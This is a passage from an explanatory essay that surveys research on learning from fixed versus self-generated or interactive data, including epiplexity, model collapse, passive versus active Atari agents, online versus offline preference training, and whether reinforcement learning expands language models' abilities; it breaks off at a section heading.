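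Swamy and colleagues think the best explanation is that checking an answer is often easier to learn than producing one. To judge routes through a maze, for example, a program only has to learn that a good route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to walk the maze it has to learn the right direction in every cell. A limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn how to judge but not how to walk. Reinforcement learning can then use computation to find a policy that the judge rates highly. Searching this way narrows the options to policies that are best under some simple rule.

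In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the language model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size. The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this with summaries of only two words, and the longer method's gain fell to about one percentage point at most. They also tried a score that counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear, in order, in the model's summary. A model that could predict this score would have to know the reference, so it could also write it out. The longer method gave no improvement on this score, although there was still room for some, since another round of direct training gave a little.

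These results fit the explanation without proving it. Two-word summaries also differ from ordinary ones in other ways, and may leave less room for improvement. Swamy and colleagues say that the tests failed to refute their hypothesis. They also expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited preference data, because the comparisons would then determine the best policy directly.

The critic is therefore right that the model's own summaries contain no new information about what people like. But the model still improved, because direct training had not extracted all the information in the stored choices. Something similar probably happened when Bou and colleagues' language model learned to multiply from a fixed set of problems and answers that showed no intermediate steps.

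### Information that takes work to reach

The inequality sets the same ceiling for every program that processes the same data, however much time it has. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) illustrates the effect of time, which the inequality leaves out, with a list of digits that are all 0 except for a single 1 in an unknown position. A list of 1,024 digits contains the 10 bits needed to specify the position. A learner with time to read only half the list gets 5.5 bits on average. If it reads the rest, it gets all 10, although the list has not changed.

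In *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), Finzi, Qiu and colleagues turn this idea into a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data X and runs within a time limit T. Each program gives a way to compress the data in two parts, by writing down the program and then whatever it fails to predict. The best program, P*, minimises the total length in bits:

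|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program, and the second term is the average length of the unpredicted remainder. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the *epiplexity* of the data, short for "epistemic complexity". They call the remainder the time-bounded entropy:

S_T(X) = |P*|  H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

The sequence 010101… has little entropy and little epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it completely. A long series of coin tosses has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because no program predicts it better than one that assigns equal probabilities to heads and tails.

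The time limit matters for data such as the output of a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence. If it turns 256 random bits into a million, the output still contains at most 256 bits of information under classical information theory. But no efficient program can predict a good generator's output without the seed, and Finzi and colleagues prove that the output's time-bounded entropy is close to its full length. For such a program, deterministic computation has created something new, but only apparent randomness, since the epiplexity stays very low.

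Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss falls steadily from 8 bits per token to 4 over 1,000 tokens, the area is about 2,000 bits. With trivial data, the loss might fall from 8 to 0 within ten tokens, giving an area of only 40 bits. With random data, it would stay at 8, giving an area of zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous, and also use a slower method that adds up the differences between a teacher network's predictions and those of a student learning from it.

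### Three rules for a row of cells

They used the slower method to study elementary cellular automata, which are among the simplest programs that can produce complicated behaviour. Each automaton is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new value based only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules.

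Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like 48 steps after a given starting row. The starting row and the rule determine the final row, so in classical terms the final row adds zero bits under every rule. For networks with limited computing power, three of the rules gave very different results.

| Rule | When a cell becomes 1 | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
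|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Its left neighbour was 0 | Fell quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Either its left neighbour was 1, or at least one of the cell and its right neighbour was 1, but not both | Made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Either the cell was 1, or at least one neighbour was 1, but not both | Fell slowly and kept falling | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because it only moves values to the right and flips them. After 48 steps the flips cancel out, and each cell has the value that started 48 places to its left. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide in partly regular ways, so a network can keep improving by learning more of these regularities.

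The three programs are almost equally long and take the same time to run, so the amount of computation does not determine how much a learner can learn from their output. Processing can produce structure that a learner could not otherwise use, but it can also produce noise or something trivial.

Another experiment shows that epiplexity also depends on the limits of the learner's computing power. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 54 for 64 steps and compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that also wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little computing power, direct prediction worked better, and its epiplexity at first rose as computing power increased. Above a certain level, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. These networks had probably learned to apply the short rule repeatedly,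 so they no longer needed a large collection of facts about moving patterns. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be uncommon with natural data, where the simple underlying program would take far too long to run.

### What this means for AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Finzi and colleagues point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes and that a short program can carry out the training, yet the trained network has tens of millions of weights. A short program could even play perfectly by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but the search time grows exponentially with board size, so nobody can run it for chess.

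An observer with unlimited computing power would learn almost nothing from AlphaZero's network, because the best moves already follow from the rules. Finzi and colleagues argue that, for observers with limited computing power, the training produced knowledge about openings, tactics and the value of pieces that was not available before. This is their interpretation, and they do not measure AlphaZero's epiplexity. The number of weights does not measure it either, since they warn elsewhere that the space needed to store a network's weights can greatly exceed the information in them.

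All of this knowledge is about the consequences of rules that somebody supplied. More self-play might uncover a better opening, but it could never reveal that a tournament had changed its rules. AlphaZero therefore shows that a program can learn a great deal about a fixed world without a dataset.

### Whether the added structure is useful

High epiplexity does not guarantee that a model has learned anything useful. Finzi and colleagues tested this with a fixed dataset of chess games. One network read each game's moves and then the final board. Another read the final board first and had to predict the moves that led to it, which is harder and had higher epiplexity. After further training, the two networks solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the network that read the board first was much better at judging which side was ahead.

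Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried to generate such data. They started with two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. One copy, the generator, wrote text, and the other, the learner, trained on it. The generator's reward was how much this training lowered the learner's loss on all the text generated so far. No person or outside program checked the text.

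After fine-tuning on seven language tasks, the learner averaged 76.7 points, against 73.9 for the original GPT-2. But the average was still 76.0 with text from a generator that never trained, and Su and colleagues note that the differences between generators were small compared with the variation between runs. The learner also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text. When both networks started from random weights, the procedure gave essentially no improvement, so the benefit depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from human writing. Mixtures of generated and real text worked better than either alone.

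The choice of reward strongly affected the text. The generator repeated itself when Su and colleagues rewarded it for text to which the learner assigned high probability, and its output drifted towards noise when they rewarded it only for progress on the current batch. These failures resemble rules 15 and 30.

Self-play between language models can stall for similar reasons. In experiments reported in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), one model proposed problems and another solved them. Stronger proposers produced problems with more learnable information, but making the solver larger helped only up to a point, after which the solver began to memorise. According to *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026), once a round of self-play contains nothing more to learn, further training amounts to the model imitating itself.

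### Model collapse

A model that only imitates itself cannot improve, except by accident. Zenil and colleagues show that if a new model trains on an old model's output with the usual loss, it reaches the lowest possible loss by copying the old model exactly. In practice the copy is not exact, because the new model learns from a finite sample.

Suppose a program generates pictures of animals, and its successor trains on 100 of them without seeing the originals. The first set has 70 cats and 30 tigers. The next might have 74 cats by chance, and the model trained on it will learn to generate cats 74% of the time. Zenil and colleagues calculate that the probability of two random pictures showing different species is multiplied, on average, by 1 − 1/N each generation, where N is the number of pictures. In this example, the probability starts at 0.42 and falls to about 0.15 after 100 generations.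 Eventually only one species is left. If a snow leopard appears in one picture out of 100, there is a 37% chance that the next set contains none, and then no later model can recover it.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this degeneration *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear first, and later the models' output may bear little resemblance to the original data. Besides the sampling error in the animal example, they identify two other causes. A model may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best approximation the model is capable of.

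They also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million weights on a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text generated by the previous one. Without any of the original text, later models became noticeably worse at predicting real articles, though they still learned part of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

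Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues object in *Position* (2025) that many studies of model collapse discard all earlier data after each generation, which developers have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if generated data accumulate alongside the real data instead of replacing them.

A simple case shows why. Suppose each generation estimates the average height of a population from a set of measurements, then generates an equally large set with that average and the original spread. Call the expected squared error of the first estimate 1. If each new set replaces the last, every generation adds another 1, and after 100 generations the error is 100. If all the sets accumulate, the second generation's new random error counts for only half of its average, the third's for a third, and so on. The squared errors add up to

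1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. This number appears in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), which also finds that keeping the original data and all later generated data can prevent collapse.

An error of 1.64 is still worse than 1, and researchers disagree partly about whether that counts as collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. Under some, any loss of accuracy is enough, while others require the error to grow without limit. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic about mixtures of real and synthetic data. It finds that, with the total amount of data held constant, performance generally suffers unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable with purely synthetic data,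 and treats keeping or accumulating real data as a way to reduce it.

Retraining on generated data does not always destroy structure. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive learners can settle on a stable, structured dataset, though only for a simplified kind of network. Even then, the inequality still applies, and the structure is not new evidence about the world.

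### Where outside information enters

An external check can change what a model learns even if the model writes all of its own training data. If a model solves a set of problems correctly 40% of the time, a perfect imitator of all its answers would also be right 40% of the time. If a verifier first removes the wrong answers, a perfect imitator of the rest would always be right on any problem the model had solved at least once. Zenil and colleagues do not regard chess self-play or theorem proving with a proof checker as closed loops, because the model does not determine what counts as a win or a valid proof.

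The verifier may supply very little information at a time. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most 1 bit, and if only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, each verdict carries about 0.01 bits on average. A proof checker's verdicts follow from rules already written down, so they are new only to a learner that could not have worked them out. A laboratory measurement can be new to any learner, however much computing power the learner has.

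Zenil and colleagues think that open-ended science is harder than games or proofs because nobody can supply a complete checker in advance. A system would have to decide what to measure and design tests that could prove it wrong. The table shows, for each procedure, where outside information enters and whether more arrives as training continues.

| Procedure | Source of outside information | Does more arrive during training? |
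|---|---|---|
| Sorting labelled photographs | Pictures and people's labels | No |
| GANs and diffusion models in their usual form | Stored pictures | No |
| Repeated training on unchecked output | The first model's training data | No, and some may disappear |
| Preference training with a frozen reward model | People's stored choices | No |
| Self-play at a board game | The rules of the game | No, but play reveals their consequences |
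| Training with a verifier | Problems, with answer keys, test cases or rules of proof | Only if people add problems or tests, though attempts reveal consequences of the existing ones |
| Learning by a robot or from laboratory experiments | The physical environment | Yes, through the results of actions |
| Retraining on people's reactions to a system | Users | Yes, whenever developers collect new reactions |

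## Experiments comparing fresh data with fixed data

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked two kittens so that when one walked, the apparatus moved the other in the same way. Both received the same visual input, but only the walking kitten could influence it, and only that kitten developed adequate vision. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) reports a similar experiment with computer programs.

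The design separates two possible advantages of acting. A learner that acts can collect information that a stored log lacks, which was the basis of the lower bounds for offline learning. It also gets data that depend on its own mistakes. If two learners receive identical data and only one chose the actions, the first advantage cannot explain a consistent difference between them.

### The tandem experiment

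Ostrovski and colleagues named their experiment after the tandem bicycle, on which both riders travel the same route but only the front one steers. The active agent played Atari games using a form of Q-learning with a neural network. It usually took the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one. It trained on batches from a replay buffer of its latest million steps.

The passive agent had a network of the same design and trained on the same batches in the same order. It never chose an action during training. It played in regular tests but learned nothing from them. Apart from which agent chose the actions during training, the two differed only in their random starting weights.

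Each run lasted 200 million steps of play. Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were good enough for the active agent. The same thing happened with another learning algorithm and on simpler control tasks.

After 100 million steps, the two networks gave the highest value to different actions in more than 75% of the states that the active agent visited, averaged over the games. Their value estimates tended to be similar for the actions that the active agent usually took, but much less similar for the other actions.

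Suppose a character in a game stands at the edge of a pit, where jumping leads to 10 points on average and waiting leads to 2. The active agent nearly always jumps, so the data contain 990 jumps and 10 waits. Both networks learn the value of jumping. With so few examples of waiting, a network's estimate of the value of waiting depends heavily on what it has learned about other actions and positions. The passive network might estimate 11 points, in which case it will wait at every pit in its next test.

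The active agent could make the same mistake, but it would then wait in its next few games, earn 2 points each time, and train on the results, which would lower its estimate. The passive agent's mistake doesn't affect what the active agent does, so the passive agent never gets the data that would correct it.

### Ruling out other explanations

Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the passive agent's failure to this kind of wrong extrapolation to rarely tried actions, and they tested several alternative explanations. One was that the passive agent's errors might have compounded, because the targets in Q-learning depend on the learner's own estimates. To test this, they gave the passive network the active network's targets, so that both were trained on the same inputs and targets. The passive network stopped overestimating values relative to the active one, but it still failed in all but the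 easiest games.

Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so insufficient training was not the cause either. The passive agent did better relative to the active agent when the active agent took more random actions. Making the game more random, by sometimes ignoring the chosen action and repeating the previous one, had no substantial effect. These results fit the diagnosis, because only the active agent's random actions add examples of neglected actions.

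Another experiment removed the difference in starting weights. Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent for part of a run and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on that play. The copy was already a good player, and its data came from the same policy it started with, but its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

The copy received new games from the original throughout, but their source was fixed because nothing the copy learned could change how the original played. In a variation, the replay buffer stopped changing at the moment of copying, so the copy trained on a fixed dataset. Its performance collapsed there too, but more slowly. The frozen buffer contained play from many earlier versions of the policy, so it probably offered a better selection of actions than the new games, which all came from a single version.

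The collapse also occurred without Q-learning. In one version, the copy only learned to predict the total reward that had followed each recorded action, which is ordinary supervised learning. Although it predicted the recorded results well, its estimates for unusual actions were poor, and a policy based on them did as badly as in the other versions.

Ostrovski and colleagues also let both agents play and fill their own buffers, then trained the passive agent on a mixture of data from both buffers. The gap between the agents shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of that data came from the passive agent's own play, and disappeared when half did. In this case the benefit does come from acting on a world, since the passive agent saw the results of its own mistakes. The world was still fixed, because the rules of the games never changed.

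They conjecture that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed distribution of data unless strong safeguards restrain the network. Most of their evidence comes from agents without such safeguards.

### Larger logs and more cautious methods

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi had already trained good Atari players from stored data in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They used the logged experience of an agent that had learned the games online. Standard algorithms trained on this log outperformed the best play in it, and a simple method that combined several value estimates also worked well. A learner trained on a fixed dataset can therefore do better than the behaviour recorded in it.

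Ostrovski and colleagues suspect that the results differ because of the amount of data available at once. The log contained 200 million steps. Their passive agents saw a comparable history over a whole run, but could draw on only the most recent million steps at any time. As the active agent improved, its early mistakes dropped out of the buffer, and with them many examples of actions that a good player avoids. A larger buffer helped the passive agent somewhat, but mostly by delaying the decline.

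The success of Agarwal and colleagues shows that the learner does not always need to act itself. But their learner relied on a log that another program had produced by acting in the same games for 200 million steps, so the result does not show that interaction is unnecessary.

Researchers have since developed offline methods that guard against wrong extrapolation. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes caution as the dominant principle in the field. Some methods imitate the recorded actions or restrict the policy to similar ones. Others lower the estimated value of actions that are rare in the log. At the pit, a method of the second kind would lower the estimated value of waiting because the log contained only ten examples of it, and the agent would jump.

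Caution hurts performance when a neglected action is better or the log is out of date. For example, if a delivery robot's log contains only trips through the left-hand corridor and that corridor is now blocked, a cautious policy might keep returning to it. Ni and colleagues want offline training to produce a policy that remembers the failed attempt, tries the other corridor, and corrects itself again if that fails too.

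Such a policy can adapt without changing its weights, as Lampinen and colleagues' agents did when they learned from stored records how to experiment. One way to train it is to consider many possible environments that all match the log but differ in situations the log doesn't cover. Ni and colleagues argue about what the field should aim for and offer no new experiment, but they point out that developers of robots and language models already routinely follow offline training with further interaction. In 2026, offline learning is increasingly used to prepare systems for acting rather than to replace it.

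Anand and colleagues trained code models on a fixed log of human programs. The smallest model's success rate on simple Python problems rose by 48%, and that of a model with 7 billion weights rose by 15%. The training took a few hours on a single processor. The smallest model did best after four passes through the data, at its most effective learning rate, but by the seventh pass it solved none of the problems.

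### The same preferences, stored or fresh answers

Preference training allows a closer comparison, because developers can use the same loss on stored or newly written responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) began with four datasets of paired responses. A preference model with 11 billion weights, rather than human raters, labeled the better response in each pair.

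In the offline version, a language model trained directly on these pairs. In the online version, a smaller preference model first learned from the same pairs. The language model then wrote two new responses to each prompt, the preference model chose between them, and the language model trained on the result. Both versions used the same prompts, loss and starting model. The online version used more computation because it also had to write responses and train a second model, but Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline version and only one for the online version.

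Each trained model was scored by how often the large preference model preferred its responses to those of a fixed opponent. The online version reached a higher peak win rate on all four datasets, though the differences were smaller for harmlessness and chatbot conversations than for summaries and helpfulness. As in Swamy and colleagues' experiments on summaries, the online version had no extra information about what the raters preferred.

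Tang and colleagues then ran their own form of the tandem experiment. They saved every pair of responses from an online run, along with the verdicts, and trained a second copy of the starting model on the saved file. When they kept the original order, the second run made the same updates from the same weights, so it reproduced the first apart from tiny numerical differences. But when they shuffled the file, most of the advantage over ordinary offline training usually disappeared.

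A fixed dataset can therefore have exactly the same effect as online learning if the same model is trained on it in the original order. The passive Atari agents also received their data in the original order, but they started with different weights, so the data corrected another network's mistakes. The performance of Tang and colleagues' models declined only when shuffling moved pairs far from their original positions.

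The order did not always matter. With the chatbot conversations, training on the shuffled file came much closer to online training. With a simpler loss that uses only the better response in each pair, the shuffled file worked about as well as online training. The gap also narrowed in larger language models on two of the three tasks where Tang and colleagues could measure it clearly.

Tang and colleagues tested whether better stored responses would let offline training catch up with online training. They trained an offline model on pairs written entirely by the finished online model, whose responses were very good, but it improved only slightly. Pairs worked better when at least one response came from the starting model, which suggests that a model learns most from comparisons involving text it is already likely to write.

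Nothing outside the computer responded to the model during these runs, so online training did better here because the model learned from its own current outputs, not because it acted on the world.

### How often a model needs new data

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated a model's training data. They trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. In the offline version, the starting model wrote all the responses. In the others, the copy of the model that wrote the responses was updated every 100, 10 or 5 training steps, or at every step. All versions learned from pairs of better and worse responses with the same basic loss, so the experiment compares older and newer data from the model itself.

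A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems against an answer key, and a frozen reward model scored the responses to general requests. The table shows the share of correct answers on a standard set of mathematics problems and how often, after adjusting for length, another language model preferred the responses to those of a reference model.

| Responses come from | Mathematics (%) | General requests (%) |
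|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| The starting model only | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| A copy updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | Not reported |
| A copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| A copy updated every 5 steps | Not tested | 78.7 |
| The current model at every step | 58.7 | 83.1 |

Offline training achieved roughly half the improvement of fully online training. But on mathematics, updating every 100 steps was enough to get the full improvement. On general requests, Lanchantin and colleagues found that waiting 100 steps between updates made training unstable with the settings they used. Between updates, the model learns from a fixed, older copy of itself, so online and offline training differ only in degree.

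Again, the benefit didn't depend on new facts from the world. Every version used the same answer key and reward model. The versions differed in which of the model's current answers they used these to score.

In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that even 50 steps was too long to wait before generating new training data. They wanted to shorten the reasoning of models that could already solve mathematics problems but used thousands of words to do so. In their method, the model writes eight solutions to each problem, a filter keeps those that are correct and no longer than 3,500 tokens, and the model trains on them as if they were human examples. It then writes new ones.

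With a model of 1.5 billion weights, this reduced the average solution from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while average accuracy on five sets of problems rose from 59.0% to 59.9%. To test whether fresh solutions mattered, Zhao and colleagues changed the schedule so that a model with 7 billion weights wrote enough solutions for 50 steps at once, trained on them, and repeated this seven times. The filter, the loss and the number of problems stayed the same. The solutions became only modestly shorter, and accuracy fell substantially.

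In this test, too, the data came from the same source throughout, since the model wrote its own solutions on both schedules. The test shows that fresh data mattered in this case, but it used only one model and one set of test problems. It is unclear why 50 steps was too long here when 100 was acceptable for Lanchantin and colleagues. Unlike this model, theirs also trained on wrong answers, which may have kept it from drifting in a bad direction between updates.

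Zhao and colleagues also found that a model's own solutions can be unsuitable for training, depending on how they are sampled. When they lowered the sampling temperature, which makes a model favour its most probable words, the solutions became too short and accuracy fell. Although the model still wrote every solution, it no longer produced them with the probabilities that training assumes.

Researchers can also adapt training data to a model's progress without having the model write any of it. In *PolicyLong*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to use very long texts. Their program finds words that the current model has difficulty predicting, searches a collection for other documents that make those words easier to predict, and joins the documents into one long training text. An earlier method did this once, with the original model. Jia and colleagues repeated it in four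 stages, each time with the latest version of the model.

Both methods trained on 4 billion tokens in total. On a test with 128,000-token texts, repeated selection scored 66.0 and selection in one pass scored 63.5. The comparison does not isolate the effect of repetition, because Jia and colleagues also added misleading documents that resembled the useful ones. A third method, which used misleading documents but did not choose them with the current model, scored 61.7. The document collection was fixed, and the model influenced only which existing documents it trained on next. It did not act on anything or train on its own writing.

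### Why a model forgets less when it learns from its own answers

Fine-tuning a model on a new task often damages abilities it already had. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes much less of this damage than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, science questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator.

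For each task, both methods used the same prompts. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate answers from an outside source, while reinforcement learning trained it on its own answers, each marked only as a success or failure. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results. As reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task, scores on unrelated tests hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task, but scores on the unrelated tests fell considerably.

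Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, while ordinary fine-tuning uses stored ones. Reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less probable, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods, one for each combination. The two that used the model's own answers preserved more of its earlier abilities, including the one that ignored wrong answers.

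To study the cause, they trained a small network to recognise whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit. For example, given a picture of a 4, the network might assign a probability of 0.5 to the label 4, 0.2 to 6, 0.1 to 8 and 0.2 to all the odd labels together. Out of 100 guesses, about 80 would be even. If the network trains only on those, its probabilities for 4, 6 and 8 approach 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. The odd labels disappear, but 4 is still 2.5 times as likely as the next most likely label.

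A person preparing a fixed set of labels might instead label half of the even digits 0 and the other half 2. These labels are equally correct for this task, but to learn them the network has to discard most of its earlier predictions about digits. Changes this large are more likely to disturb other abilities, in this case recognising pictures of clothes.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change with the KL divergence, which indicates how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting with language models and 96% in the digit experiment, where the training method made no further difference to this relationship. They also proved, for a simplified case, that policy gradient methods settle on the solution closest to the original model.

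If forgetting depends on closeness to the original network, a fixed dataset with the right labels should limit it as well as reinforcement learning does. The digit task was simple enough for Shenfeld and colleagues to calculate the correct labelling that was closest to the original network. Supervised training on that labelling caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched the reinforcement learning result.

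Interaction was therefore useful for finding suitable data, and a learner that got the same kind of data elsewhere did not need to interact. For most real tasks, nobody can calculate the best set of answers beforehand, but a model can approximate it by writing answers and keeping those that work.

### When another author's data are better

A direct test of authorship would change only which model wrote the responses. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), a study of preference training in several European languages, came close to this. Its main model, EuroLLM-9B, wrote 64 responses to each prompt. A reward model scored them, and EuroLLM trained on pairs made from the best response and a distinctly weaker one. The study then repeated the procedure with responses from a smaller model, aya-3B.

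EuroLLM improved in 10 of 14 settings, by up to 3.6 points, when it trained on its own responses. When it trained on aya-3B's responses, it gained at most 1.7 points and often nothing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains require a model's own data, but the differences are small. When EuroLLM trained on all seven languages together, its average gain was about 0.4 points with its own responses and 0.2 with aya-3B's, and in Danish aya-3B's responses worked better.

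The other model was also a third of the size, so its responses may have been worse, and it used a much lower sampling temperature, so they were probably less varied. To isolate the effect of which model wrote the responses, an experiment would need a second model whose responses were as good and as varied as EuroLLM's own.

A model could get worse even when trained on its own responses. When aya-3B was trained to imitate only the highest-scoring of its responses, its results worsened in every language, by more than 10 points in Italian. The learning rate was 40 times as high as in the training on pairs, which may explain part of the decline.

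Zhang and colleagues also compared training on a single set of stored responses from EuroLLM with training on new ones generated throughout the run. On Danish tasks, training on the stored responses improved scores by about 0.6 points, while the online version stayed within 0.2 points of where it started. They think the online model learned to exploit the reward model's biases. They describe the result as suggestive because the test covered one language and the online version generated only 16 responses per prompt.

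In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found much larger differences in both directions. They trained three language models on either a stored collection of responses from other sources or each model's own responses. The prompts came from the same collection, and the same preference model judged both kinds of response pairs. The table shows how often each model's responses beat reference responses, adjusted for length.

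| Model | Before training | After stored responses | After its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8 billion weights | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr, 7 billion weights | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion weights | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from the stored ones. Zephyr gained less than half as much, and Phi-2 became slightly worse. Before this training, Zephyr and Phi-2 wrote much weaker responses than Llama-3. If a model writes two poor responses to a prompt, even a perfect judge can only pick the less poor one.

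Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. At first, a model needs diverse examples to learn what people prefer, and responses from other sources are more diverse. It then benefits more from high-quality comparisons close to its own way of writing. Zephyr's second round of training supports this explanation. After a first round on stored responses, a second round on stored responses added 3.0 points, while a second round on its own responses added 12.5.

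## Whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities

Sun and colleagues' weaker models gained less from their own responses than from stored ones, and critics can build a general objection on this result. A base model, a language model trained only to predict text, gets its abilities from a fixed dataset. Reinforcement learning may only make its better answers more frequent. If so, everything the model can do still comes from that dataset, even though it produced new training data by acting, and a weaker form of the charge holds.

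### Counting the problems a model solves in many attempts

Researchers mostly test this idea on mathematics and programming, where a verifier can check thousands of answers. Asking each question once isn't enough, because a base model may be able to solve a problem but rarely do so. They therefore use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

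1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a probability p = 0.01 of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt nearly always fails, but 256 attempts include at least one success about 92% of the time. If reinforcement learning then raises p to 0.6, pass@1 rises from 1% to 60%, while pass@256 rises only from about 92% to nearly 100%. A large gain at k = 1 that vanishes at large k therefore suggests that the base model could already find the answers.

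Nobody knows p exactly. In practice, the model writes n answers, a verifier finds that c of them are correct, and researchers calculate how often a random selection of k answers would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If one answer out of four is correct, half of all possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 0.5.

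A trained model can score lower than its base model on pass@k when k is large. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises the success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) opened the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which reported this pattern in many open models. They compared models of up to 32 billion weights before and after reinforcement learning, on problems in mathematics, programming and interpreting diagrams. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the original models usually caught up and then overtook them. On one set of mathematics problems, the largest original model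 led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts per problem. The paper won a runner-up award for best paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

The researchers also compared which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students, a base model with 7 billion weights solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

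Lucky guesses could have inflated the AIME scores. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing with 1,024 attempts per problem, as in this test, would get about 64% of the problems right at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and read its solutions to the hardest remaining problems. It had answered seven of these correctly, and for five of the six they could judge clearly, at least one solution was valid. The results were similar on programming problems, where programs rarely pass a full set of tests by luck.

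Longer training increased the contrast. In one run, pass@1 on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. On an easier set of problems, though, models trained with six different reinforcement learning algorithms all scored slightly higher than the base model at k = 256, between 96.4% and 97.4% compared with 96.2%.

Yue and colleagues found a clearer expansion of a model's abilities when it was trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. It scored well above the base model at every k. This is a problem for the common reply, because a stored dataset from another model gave the model abilities that its own trial and error had not.

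Yue and colleagues attribute the limits of reinforcement learning to the vast number of texts a language model can write. A Go program can begin with random moves, because even a random game has a winner. A language model that began with random words would almost never write a correct proof, so developers start from a base model that already writes sensibly. This base model then guides the search. Attempts that differ greatly from its usual output are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so training reinforces what the model was already likely to write. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration, or longer interaction with an environment that responds, might overcome this limit.

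### Borrowing four words in a hundred

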